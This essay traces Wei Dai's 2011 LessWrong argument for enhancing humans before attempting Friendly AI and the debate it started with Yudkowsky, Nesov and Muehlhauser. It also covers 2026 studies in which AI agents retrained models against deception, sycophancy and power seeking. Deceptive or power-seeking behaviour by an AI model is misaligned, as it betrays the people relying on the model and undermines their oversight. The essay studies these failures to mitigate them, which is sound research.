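# Wei Dai's "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" and the dispute over the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI plan

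## The Singularity Institute's plan and the post that questioned it

"Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" is a short essay that Wei Dai posted on 13 July 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. Dai asked how a small circle of people worried about superintelligent machines could best use their influence. He leaned towards making people more intelligent first and holding AI back in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading figure in that circle, had rejected this approach. In 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

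In this dispute, "Singularity" means the arrival of intelligence far above the human level. According to LessWrong's *Singularity* entry, Yudkowsky sorted the word's meanings into three schools: Ray Kurzweil's exponential progress in technology, Vernor Vinge's horizon past which humans can no longer foresee events, and I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which a mind able to improve itself gets better at improving itself. Most participants in the dispute expected the Singularity to come through an intelligence explosion. In their 2010 statement *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues said the institute aimed to lower the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

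A Friendly AI (FAI) is a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. An unFriendly AI (UFAI) is a superintelligent AI without such goals, even if it isn't hostile to anyone and its builders meant well. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky had tried to describe the design an FAI would need.

Intelligence amplification (IA) means making people more intelligent by genetic, medical or other methods. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain. The "AI first" strategy is to build Friendly AI directly, while the "IA first" strategy is to enhance or upload people before anyone tries to build it.

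### The plan

The institute planned to work out the theory of Friendly AI and then build one before anyone else built a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky gave the reasoning for this plan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had signed the chapter's draft for the institute (Yudkowsky, 2006).

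Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A worldwide halt to AI research needs nearly everyone, and a single secret project would defeat it. Legislation needs a majority. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money, and he thought a hundred million dollars would be far easier to get than global political change.

Whether a local strategy is enough depends on what the first superintelligence can do. If the first AI past some threshold of self-improvement could destroy humanity if unFriendly, and could stop later dangerous AIs if Friendly, the outcome depends almost entirely on that AI. One team that succeeds once would then be enough, and laws that make most AIs safe would not help if the first AI were an exception. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. To show how fast an AI might advance, he sketched one that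 gets from protein folding to molecular nanotechnology in about a week, though he presented the sketch only as something he had imagined. His working rule was "The first AI must be Friendly." He added that if AI turned out to grow slowly, people could switch to making the majority of AIs Friendly, and the earlier preparation would still be useful.

One objection to the plan was that nobody yet knew enough to start, and that anyone who tried would fail or produce pseudo-results. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought the necessary knowledge existed but was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary psychology and several other fields, with no curriculum to bring it together. Researchers would need to train full-time for years, perhaps ten, and more money would not speed this up much. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he expected a thousand scientists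 to rewrite their grant proposals to mention Friendly AI, and most of the output to be noise. He preferred multi-year grants for young researchers who had come to the problem on their own. But he did not accept unreadiness as a reason to stop, since the risk would remain even if people were unable to manage it.

### The bird and the 747

Like people who wanted enhancement first, Yudkowsky did not believe that humanity could go on indefinitely with no mind above the present human limit. He suspected that in the long run people either become smarter or die out. He insisted on asking which ways of reaching greater intelligence were possible before asking which was most appealing.

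Yudkowsky took as his test case the most ambitious form of uploading, in which somebody scans a person neuron by neuron and upgrades the copy until it is superintelligent, all before anyone builds an AI. He found this order of events implausible. A fine enough scanner would most probably require molecular nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains together. Neuroscientists would by then have spent years studying detailed pictures of neural circuits. To improve the copy, rather than just run it, they would have to understand how the brain's high-level functions add up to intelligence. People with those computers and that understanding would already have more than they needed to build an AI.

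The comparison with aircraft illustrates the same argument, with a bird standing for the human brain and a 747 for an AI designed from nothing. Building a 747 from scratch is hard. The alternative is to enlarge a living bird by stages to the size of a 747, keeping it alive and reasonably comfortable throughout, until it flies as fast as the airliner. This would still require a theory of aerodynamics, even though the bird can already fly. Nobody could redesign a bird on that scale without knowing how flight works, and an engineer who knows that can build the aeroplane. Yudkowsky expected the 747 to prove easier, and thought that the finished machine might then upgrade the bird.

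This argument works well against *upgrading* a brain but less well against copying one. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described an upload as software with human-level intelligence that people make with "little understanding of how the brain works", much as programmers move a program to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. If Hanson was right, people could copy a brain well before they understood it. Yudkowsky's footnote also weakens the nanotechnology step, since it mentions Ralph Merkle's suggestion that ordinary advances in imaging, such as better electron microscopy, might be enough to upload a whole brain. Cloning and embryo selection, the methods Dai would put first, require no theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky did say that he had aimed the argument at a deliberately extreme case.

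He answered proposals for milder enhancement differently. He argued that raising an average person's IQ to 140 adds nothing to what humanity can do, because such people already exist, and that only a mind beyond the human range would be a new resource. Anyone offering less should explain why the time and effort would not be better spent finding an extremely smart living person to work on the problem. That is a fair challenge to a drug that sharpens attention, but it seems to me less decisive against a programme that would multiply the number of people at the very top of the human range, where there may be only a handful to find.

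Yudkowsky argued that enhancement also has safety problems. Natural selection tuned the brain to work within narrow limits, and a shift in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to cause schizophrenia. The further an enhanced person moves from the ancestral design, the greater the risk of madness, and a mad or malicious person of more than human intelligence might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He acknowledged that enhancement has a real advantage, since a kind human being starts out with the whole of human morality, which the designers of an AI have to put there. But designers can also give an AI safety margins that evolution never gave the brain. He also feared that biology would be too slow, that regulators would not approve the experiments, and that even geniuses need years to learn their trade.

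Yudkowsky concluded that a capable researcher who deliberately stays out of Friendly AI, waiting for enhanced humans to do it better, helps only in "a relatively small region of possibility". Across a large region, holding back is irrelevant or harmful. This is a narrower claim than that AI is the better road. If AI is much harder than enhancement, the enhanced humans arrive in time whether the researcher waits or works. If AI is easier, somebody careless builds it first, and waiting proves fatal.

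But the region is small only if failed work on Friendly AI does no damage. If such work can speed up other people's AI projects or produce an unFriendly AI, the researcher should have stayed away in many more cases.

Yudkowsky was not strongly confident that Friendly AI is easier or safer than augmenting humans. He had considered both at the start of his career and chose AI mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to come in time. He wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was easier, safer and strong enough to matter.

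### Dai's question

Wei Dai is a computer engineer and cryptographer who in 1998 proposed b-money, a design for electronic cash that the Bitcoin white paper cites. LessWrong readers knew him for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its circumstances.

Dai published "Outline of possible Singularity scenarios (that are not completely disastrous)" a week before the strategy post, on 6 July 2011 according to LessWrong's listing. He imagined picking out the futures in which humanity or its values survive and tracing each one backwards. The post is a bare list, written mostly for his own reference and arranged by whether uploads, amplified humans, or AI written from scratch come first. Under amplification he included a government project to make a million clones of the mathematician John von Neumann, a market in genetic enhancement,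 drugs, and direct links between brains and computers. Under AI from scratch he distinguished projects by their size and secrecy, and by whether the builders plan for Friendliness or a tolerable outcome emerges without a plan.

A commenter objected that amplification and AI are not competing alternatives, because people already think with the help of machines and will increasingly do so. Dai replied that amplification would count as coming first if purely artificial minds overtook augmented humans in total intelligence, power and wealth at a point well above today's human level. He also added a heading for developing both simultaneously.

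The outline contains no advice because Dai thought people should survey the possible outcomes before choosing among them. On 13 July he turned to that choice, asking "In what direction should we nudge the future" to get the best chance of a good Singularity, and the most from it. By "we" he meant the institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, LessWrong and their sympathisers. He had considered two other wordings. One was to ask what quest to embark upon to save the world, which he took to be Yudkowsky's instinctive way of putting it. He worried that talk of quests engages the part of the mind that shows off instead of the part that plans. The other was to ask which strategy maximises expected utility, which he thought too technical for human intuition to grasp. The wording matters a little, because a person looking for a quest is unlikely to conclude that the best move is to postpone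 the central task. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, opened his 2012 series *AI Risk and Opportunity* with Dai's question, replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion".

Dai assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, whether built from scratch or reached by improving human minds. Without one, he thought, the result would probably be either an unFriendly superintelligence or the collapse of civilisation. A world with no intelligence above the human baseline did not look stable to him over the billions of years the universe has left. Yudkowsky had said nearly the same, so they shared a goal and disagreed about the order of events. One commenter asked why anyone should want a Singularity, since ordinary or moderately enhanced people could probably cure ageing and settle space by themselves. That may well be true,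 but Dai's premise was about stability, and a civilisation that does not need a superintelligence can still contain somebody who builds one. The premise is weak on timescale, because instability over billions of years suggests the problem will arise eventually but gives no reason to expect it this century.

Dai concluded from this that people of present-day intelligence would probably fail to build a Friendly AI, even with unlimited money, and ran a high risk of producing an unFriendly one or helping others to. He preferred to raise human intelligence first, through cloning, embryo selection, drugs, surgery or brain emulation, and to try to delay serious AI work until the new minds were ready. He thought human values would be more likely to keep some influence on the future if this effort failed than if an AI project did. He offered all this as intuition. He saw the difficulty of Friendly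 AI as one of logical and philosophical uncertainty, doubt that comes more from unfinished reasoning and unsettled concepts than from missing observations, and he knew of no good formal tools for handling it.

Dai's argument in the post was about the whole present range of human ability, not small teams as such. His proviso about unlimited money would make little sense as a complaint about one underfunded nonprofit. He named the institute only to explain whom he meant by "we". In the earlier outline, he listed "small organization" as one of four possible sizes for an AI project, without judging it. He expressed his worries about a small group attempting the job in comments and later posts.

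Dai himself brought Yudkowsky's case into the thread. Justin Shovelain, who had independently circulated a draft in favour of IA first, had told him that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai was surprised that so few people were speaking up for AI first, so he looked for the argument, found it in the 2008 chapter, and pasted its closing paragraphs into a comment. He added a brief rejoinder about the harm that an attempt at Friendly AI might do, and said he should probably write a longer one.

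The chapter and the post have more in common than the labels "AI first" and "IA first" suggest, since neither Yudkowsky nor Dai thought that money would solve the problem. Yudkowsky believed that the missing ingredient was preparation, which able people can acquire in ten years of study, while Dai suspected that it was intelligence, which they cannot acquire that way.

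## Could people of today's intelligence build Friendly AI?

Dai thought the answer was probably no, and he put part of the intuition behind it into a short argument:

1. Building a Friendly AI takes some minimum level of intelligence, below which the chance of success is negligible.
2. Humans seem at best just barely smart enough to build a superintelligent unFriendly AI.
3. It would be surprising if FAI and UFAI turned out to need the same minimum.
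4. So humans probably fall short of the minimum for FAI.

Dai left the conclusion to the reader. He assumed that an FAI is at least as hard to build as a UFAI, so if the minimum intelligence needed for each differs, the minimum for FAI is higher. But that higher minimum could still be below the human level. If, on an invented scale, a UFAI took 100 units of intelligence and an FAI took 110, builders at 102 could make only a UFAI, but builders at 120 could make either. The conclusion that humans cannot build an FAI therefore depends on the words "just barely". It follows only if humans exceed the minimum for UFAI by less than the difference between the two minimums, and Dai estimated neither amount.

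He said that if building a Friendly AI took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in trying to build one first. On the usual IQ scale, a score of 200 is so rare that the expected number of such people alive today is less than one.

Dai assumed that the risk of accidentally building a UFAI, or of helping somebody else to build one, follows an inverted U as the builders' intelligence increases. People of low ability are harmless because they cannot make anything that works, while people of very high ability either get the goals right or see that they can't and stop. The risk peaks among people who can build a superintelligence but cannot make it Friendly. If humans have only just passed the minimum intelligence needed to build a UFAI, they are on the rising side of this curve, and becoming slightly smarter would make them more dangerous. Dai's preferred strategy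 needs a gain in intelligence large enough to take the builders past the peak.

Dai suggested that people could improve their intuitions on such questions by studying the history of AI and of philosophy, or by practising to counter known cognitive biases. He doubted that this would lead people with very different initial views to agree.

### Whether time can replace intelligence

Some commenters objected to the word "barely". One observed that humans seem barely smart enough to do many things, especially when those things are first becoming possible. This is a good objection, because the impression of being at the limit would then reflect how much people know rather than how intelligent they are. Another commenter noted that people had developed probability theory within the last 500 years, utility theory within the last 100 and a formal theory of causality within the last 50. Even at one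 fundamental breakthrough per century, this commenter was not comfortable predicting that humans in 500 years would be just barely able to build a UFAI.

Dai answered that such a long horizon didn't matter to the choice of strategy, because if AI takes more than a century, uploads or enhanced humans will probably arrive first without any special push. "AI first" is therefore a real option only if AI becomes possible within 100 years. The commenter found the claim much more plausible in that form. Someone else preferred a cutoff of 150 years, since civilisation might suffer a setback and both uploading and enhancement might take longer than expected.

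A commenter made the related objection that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates. Humans invented both windmills and space shuttles, and the commenter argued that a species too dim for the shuttle would probably have missed the windmill too. Dai replied that a windmill takes some mechanical intuition plus trial and error, whereas a shuttle takes higher mathematics and computers, which nobody below a certain IQ can understand, let alone invent. He could imagine a population that reached windmills and stagnated there. The commenter thought that even this population would eventually build the shuttle if it stumbled on something like science and avoided collapse for long enough, because less able people can still learn and do science, though they take longer and each of them masters less.

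The commenter conceded that FAI would take longer than UFAI, other things being equal, so the disagreement is largely about speed. If slow accumulation can get people to Friendly AI, they still have to get there before someone builds UFAI. Accumulation also works best where people can watch a design fail and try again. A builder can do that with a windmill, but if a superintelligence with the wrong goals is fatal, nobody will be able to learn from the first failure.

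Another commenter suspected that Dai overestimated the value of intelligence, and asked whether, if somebody builds a general AI, researchers of John von Neumann's ability would be even twice as likely as merely very bright ones to make it Friendly. Dai gave no evidence that they would. He replied that if the attempt was unacceptably risky even for such people, they would realise it and choose a less direct route, such as first creating a second, more capable generation of enhanced minds, provided they were no less rational than people are now. In this reply, intelligence helps by making people more prudent rather than more skilled, so Dai needs some reason to think that very intelligent people judge such risks better.

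In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided that they worked on the right problems and were not racing builders of unfriendly AI. If they failed, he thought the reason would more likely be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill than a lack of intelligence. He was not confident that either rationality or philosophical skill improves predictably with IQ above about 140, and cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on the differences between IQ and rationality. He also knew too many high-IQ people who would count it a win if an AI maximised Kolmogorov complexity, roughly a measure of how hard something is to compress.

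On the other hand, he thought it a good sign that atheism rises with IQ above 140. A commenter checked the article he had linked and found that it showed only that the most prestigious scientists are more atheistic than scientists in general. So neither Dai nor Muehlhauser had much data on how judgement changes at the highest IQs.

Dai could accept Muehlhauser's whole estimate and still expect humans to fail in practice, because Muehlhauser called UFAI the "strictly easier" problem and his 50 to 150 years applied only to a world without a race. One of Muehlhauser's readers suggested a better question than whether success is possible. The reader asked how often a team with IQs of 150 is right when it believes that it has a Friendly AI, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often.

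### Proof and the history of philosophy

Dai raised a similar question in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), where he asked how any FAI team could meet very high standards of proof. He was answering Carl Shulman, who had argued that one purpose of a small, well-chosen team is to have people who can abandon a design they cannot show to be safe. Shulman expected such a team to adopt those standards if everything else about it was optimised.

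An FAI design contains many philosophical assumptions, some of them implicit, such as what is valuable and what counts as a good decision. A superintelligence might make those assumptions permanent, so they would have to be complete and correct. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but in Dai's view they have fully solved virtually no significant problem. Judging by that record, a team is very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to many such problems at once. Dai called this taking the "outside view", which means predicting from how similar attempts have gone instead of from the details of the case. He followed Yudkowsky's own rule, which is to take the outside view when problems have similar causes, optimism is high and unforeseen trouble is common.

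A commenter objected that philosophy's record is biased, because once philosophers solve a problem, people stop calling it philosophy and hand it to a science. Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy were the easier ones, where a mathematical proof or an experiment could confirm the answer. He did not think the problems in Friendly AI were like this. The commenter answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. This weakens the forecast, but it doesn't give a team a way to know that it has succeeded.

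Yudkowsky expected the true answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once people had cleared away the confusion. Dai pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP, an open question about the limits of efficient computation, fits in a single bit and is still hard to find. He also knew of no equivalent of a mathematical proof for justifying philosophical answers. People can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in it.

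Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with philosophers, whose ways of thinking seemed to him completely unlike his own. He accepted a comparison with Gary Drescher, who had reached the same solution to free will. Yudkowsky would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades on another problem using Yudkowsky's methods, presumably without success. Dai asked why the comparison class should be so small. The people who first devised Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of learning from evidence, had missed problems that others found later. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved metaethics, but Dai had found the solution unsatisfactory. Dai feared that Yudkowsky would wrongly believe he had solved the problems ("What I'm afraid of is that you'll solve them incorrectly"), not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

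A formal proof would not remove this worry. In a related thread, one participant noted that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish valid proofs of security that rest on the wrong definition of security. A proof that an AI is safe could likewise rest on the wrong definition of safety, with less time to find the mistake.

Paul Christiano, who was then affiliated with MIRI but disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points, questioned a different premise, that a good outcome requires someone to solve hard philosophical problems first. He thought people could aim for machines that pursue what their owners would have wanted after longer thought, or machines that leave their owners in control of further choices. Whether a given machine does this, he argued, is mostly an empirical question, even if it is hard to test. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, so he thought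 it would be odd if all of them required solving an open problem in philosophy.

Christiano asked for one example of a problem that people must solve before human-level AI arrives. Dai said he couldn't name one because each AI design brings its own problems, but that "thought longer" and "remain in control" need defining. Christiano answered that people often achieve things they cannot formally define. This seems right, though limited, and it leaves Dai's case weaker against a modest system under human control than against a superintelligence that acts on its first instructions forever. Dai was not reassured by the appeal to empirical questions either, because finding security holes in a program is also empirical and hard to test, and people do it badly.

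### Machines among the builders

One commenter in the 2011 thread expected slightly less advanced machines, working in symbiosis with people, to build the advanced ones, whereas everyone so far had pictured humans working alone. The commenter thought it would hardly matter that these people were genetically no different from those who "barely managed to make flint axe heads". If so, Dai's minimum should be compared with the combined intelligence of humans and their machines.

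By 2026 researchers could test a limited version of this idea. They worked on alignment, the usual name today for the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals and behaviour people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking.

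For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. Each agent read a literature survey, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score, then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. It was averaged over three to five tests so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test hidden from them. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

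For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the contest was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

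A smaller experiment comes closer to what the 2011 commenter had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results are evidence against the simple view that unaided human talent sets the limit, but they are much weaker evidence about the minimum intelligence needed to build Friendly AI. The agents succeeded on problems with a score, where trial and error works, like the windmills in the 2011 exchange. Humans had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and had built the tests. Dai's argument from philosophy concerns cases where nobody knows how to write the test. Chen and colleagues limited their claims to measurable failures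 and cited a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgement would let its errors pass.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied work that has no such score. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model, then to discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They assembled 92 pairs of proposals from the clearest preferences and asked AI models to pick the better one in each. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Because there were so few pairs,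 each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The human figures may matter more for Dai's question. Baig and colleagues put agreement among the researchers at only 53% before discussion and before selecting the confident ratings. Some of the disagreement was real and some came from misreading. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* also complained that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Even so, if experts often cannot agree on which safety proposal is better, it is hard to see how they would recognise a finished design as safe. That supports Dai's doubt about proof, though it doesn't show that more intelligent experts would agree more.

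Research outside safety points to a different weakness in the models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals used the fields' tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) placed the bottleneck earlier in the research process, in turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. He thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months.

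Progress on the measurable problems may help with the others. Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work on the methods people use to check AI output, which would make the harder research easier to evaluate. This would be the kind of accumulation the windmill commenter described, at machine speed. However, Chen and colleagues worried that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, with machine help the builders' ability to make a superintelligence would grow faster than their ability to make it Friendly, which would move them towards the peak of Dai's curve. Dai's view of what is missing has changed little. In a later comment, Dai wrote that such problems seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, an account of the right way to think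 about questions like values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

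## Does trying to build Friendly AI raise the danger?

Yudkowsky had written that if AI proved far harder than human enhancement, there would be "no harm done" by an early start on Friendly AI (FAI). In the 2011 thread, Dai responded by considering the difficulty of FAI and unFriendly AI (UFAI) separately. He found it plausible that a UFAI is about as hard to build as enhanced humans are to produce, and that an FAI is much harder than either. If so, he argued, people who attempt an FAI will probably fail, and meanwhile they will draw resources away from enhancement and also help UFAI come first in other ways.

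This answer depends on UFAI and enhancement being close enough in timing that a small push can change which arrives first. One commenter suspected that UFAI is much easier than enhancement, in which case it will probably arrive first whether or not anybody works on Friendly AI. So Dai's argument, like Yudkowsky's, is strong only in part of the range of possible difficulties, and neither of them estimated how large that part is.

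The point about resources is the weaker half of Dai's answer. Donors can move money between causes, but a mathematician who works on decision theory can't easily switch to embryology. The few people working on Friendly AI in 2011 could hardly have sped up genetics or neuroscience much by switching. The harm Dai feared must therefore come mainly from their work helping the development of UFAI.

Another commenter set out the objection Yudkowsky's side would probably make. If humans are clever enough to build a UFAI, economic and political forces will drive somebody to build it within a few decades, and smarter humans will come too late. Dai replied that an FAI will probably come too late as well, because it is at least as hard to build as a UFAI. The difficulty of producing smarter humans seemed to him logically independent of both, so enhancement at least has a chance of being easier. That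 is fair, but independence also means enhancement could be the slowest of the three.

### How the work could help unFriendly AI

In the same reply, Dai listed several ways an attempt at Friendly AI could backfire. One is that many people are competitive by nature, so a project to build a Friendly AI gives others an extra motive to build their own AI. Dai offered no example. The effect requires rivals who notice the project and believe it might work, so it would matter more for a large, well-funded attempt than for a handful of theorists.

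He also expected the builders' ideas and code to leak to people who care little about Friendliness, unless secrecy and security were nearly perfect. A rival can use whatever makes an AI more capable and ignore the rest, so a leak of half-finished work may help a UFAI project without helping anyone trying to build an FAI. Yudkowsky took this danger seriously and, by another participant's account, was reluctant to release work that he thought relevant to building general AI.

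The builders might also create a UFAI by accident, though this becomes a serious danger only late in a project. Dai had pictured this risk as an inverted U.

Finally, Dai thought it hard to campaign against AI while building one. Anyone who wants to delay UFAI has to persuade the public and governments that AI is dangerous, and they may reasonably ask why the campaigners should be allowed to build it. MIRI's later history fits this, though it is only one case. By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI was shifting away from the research that would have made such a campaign awkward. Readers of the update discussed how a research organisation would manage the move into policy, and one noted that MIRI now listed cooperation to halt AI progress as a priority.

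### Research that helps only one side

Dai's first remedy was to choose topics more carefully. In the 2011 thread he asked whether people interested in Friendly AI should avoid "dual use" research, meaning work equally useful for building an unfriendly AI. He considered metaphilosophy single use, along with metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Someone building an AI without regard to human values needs neither. He considered logical uncertainty dual use, because any powerful reasoner must deal with mathematical statements it has not proved or refuted. He considered decision theory dual use too, but less so. Researchers could work on such topics in secret, but he doubted that they would keep the secrets for long.

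Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, wrote in 2012 that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI, though in another comment he admitted having trouble stopping. He was concerned that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, might fail because its decision theory is wrong, and that the people trying to turn it into a practical AI did not seem to realise this. Publishing the correction could help them succeed.

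Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor interested in decision theory, did not think the topics could be separated. He had seen work on decision theory clarify what beliefs and decisions are, and where in a person to look for preferences. An FAI has to get those things right. He wrote, "If we all stop developing FAI theory, we lose automatically". Dai answered that he wanted a pause only until uploads or enhanced humans arrived, or until it became clear that AI was so much easier than enhancement that people had to attempt FAI directly.

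The question of indirect help has outlasted the particular topics. In November 2025 a participant in the discussion of Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argued that AI capabilities research is a special case because it directly involves building something dangerous. Someone replied by asking about a theoretical advance that would greatly help such research without building anything. They added that even a more capable AI does harm only after other people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. Judged by directness alone, work on decision theory seems blameless. But Dai's 2011 argument is about likely consequences, so the number of steps between a theorem and a disaster matters only if some of the steps are improbable.

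### The exchange of March 2012

The dispute became more specific in March 2012, in comments on the opening post of Muehlhauser's series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. Dai now doubted that choosing safe topics would work. He wrote that it is hard to tell in advance whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop once research has momentum. He also argued that work on one problem leads to others. Yudkowsky had proposed that an FAI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. To work this out, researchers have to understand what a preference is, which leads them to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. So a field that starts with ethics moves towards topics that help anyone build an AI. Even if the first researchers are careful, their publications will attract less careful ones, some of whom will publish unsafe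 results to gain an academic reputation.

Muehlhauser replied that he, Yudkowsky and many others agreed with these points. He said Yudkowsky seemed "pretty set on only doing a basement-style FAI team" (a small closed group), perhaps because Yudkowsky had thought about the situation longer and harder. Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives. Elsewhere in the discussion, he told a critic that he was not committed to building an FAI at all, and certainly not to "9-researchers-in-a-basement FAI".

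Dai was puzzled because the institute already seemed to have departed from the closed plan. It supported research associates who could publish openly, and Muehlhauser had published a list of open problems. Dai asked why, if people at the institute knew about the slide from safe to unsafe topics, nobody had raised it when they discussed publishing papers on updateless decision theory. Muehlhauser answered that open work has benefits as well as drawbacks, and pointed to a comment by Nesov.

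Nesov had proposed starting with open research and closing it later. He argued that an open effort develops theory faster and can attract the brilliant young mathematicians a closed project will need, but that nobody should run an open project near the end, when people know enough to build something. Since the theory was then "nil", he thought it was too early to close. Dai objected that this plan assumes somebody will eventually try to build an FAI. If people may well decide never to have unenhanced humans build one, they gain much less by preparing for it. He added that an open field is hard to stop, so its founders would have to stop encouraging it well before the closed project began.

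Dai then tried to find the source of the disagreement. He argued that open research is worth its risks only if there is a significant chance of building an FAI before some UFAI project takes off, and Nesov had agreed that this chance was "tiny". Nesov said he wanted to increase the chance, however small it was. Dai pointed out that doing so could still be harmful overall, since open research also makes UFAI more likely to arrive before uploads or enhanced humans can make their own attempt.

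Nesov agreed that if the present generation has only a tiny chance and its enhanced successors have a substantial one, it is better to sacrifice the first attempt for the second. But he thought the successors' chance was tiny too, and he now saw that this was where they disagreed. Whole brain emulation would give Friendly AI researchers thousands of subjective years to think, against perhaps 50 to 80 years without it, but it would give the same extra time to everybody building AI carelessly. Unless people who cared about Friendliness came to dominate the technology, which he thought unlikely, emulation would only speed up the race between the two groups.

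Dai expected the later race to be fairer, since a small lead might be enough to win it. He also thought a group that dominated brain emulation would have no strong reason to rush into building an AI, and could take time to think. Nesov replied that such a group might rush out of "natural stupidity". He saw this as a reason to develop the theory now, so that deliberate delay would be a respectable position by then.

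Nesov also distinguished the risk in a given period from the risk of never succeeding. He argued that if a catastrophe will otherwise happen sooner or later, it is worth bringing it closer to gain a small chance of avoiding it altogether. A world that has escaped disaster so far can still suffer one, but he considered an FAI, once built, a stable outcome. He recalled estimating the chance of never solving Friendly AI at about 97% if nobody researched it before brain emulation, and 95% if people did.

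He gave these figures from memory and showed no calculation, so the two-point difference is very rough. Another commenter distrusted the whole method, arguing that people should not accept a fairly predictable near-term loss for the sake of long-term effects they cannot predict. This commenter wanted research to halt until its supporters reached agreement with Dai and others who had reservations.

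### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the prospects of the enhanced humans. Let *f* be the chance that direct work produces an FAI. Let *s* be the chance that humanity safely reaches the stage of enhanced humans if nobody does that work, *d* the amount by which the work lowers *s*, and *w* the chance that the enhanced humans then succeed. Without direct work the chance of a good outcome is *sw*. With it, either the work succeeds or, failing that, the enhanced humans get a somewhat smaller chance to try. The work pays if

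*f* + (1 − *f*)(*s* − *d*)*w* > *sw*

or, rearranged,

*f* > *dw* / (1 − (*s* − *d*)*w*).

If *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, direct work cuts the chance of reaching enhanced humans from 50% to 40%. If those humans would have a 30% chance of success, direct work needs more than about a 3.4% chance of success to be worth doing. If they would have only a 5% chance, it needs more than about 0.5%, because little is lost by making their arrival less likely when they would probably fail anyway.

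With the same invented *s* and *d*, Nesov's figures correspond to a *w* of 6% and an *f* of about 2.7%. Direct work then raises the overall chance of success from 3% to 5%. If *w* were 30% and everything else stayed the same, the work would lower the overall chance from 15% to about 14.3%. So Dai and Nesov could agree that direct work had a tiny chance of success, and on how much damage it did, but still reach opposite conclusions. Dai's conclusion requires a substantial *w*. He gave some grounds for one in 2011, when he argued that smarter people would see the danger of UFAI more clearly and be less tempted to skimp on safety.

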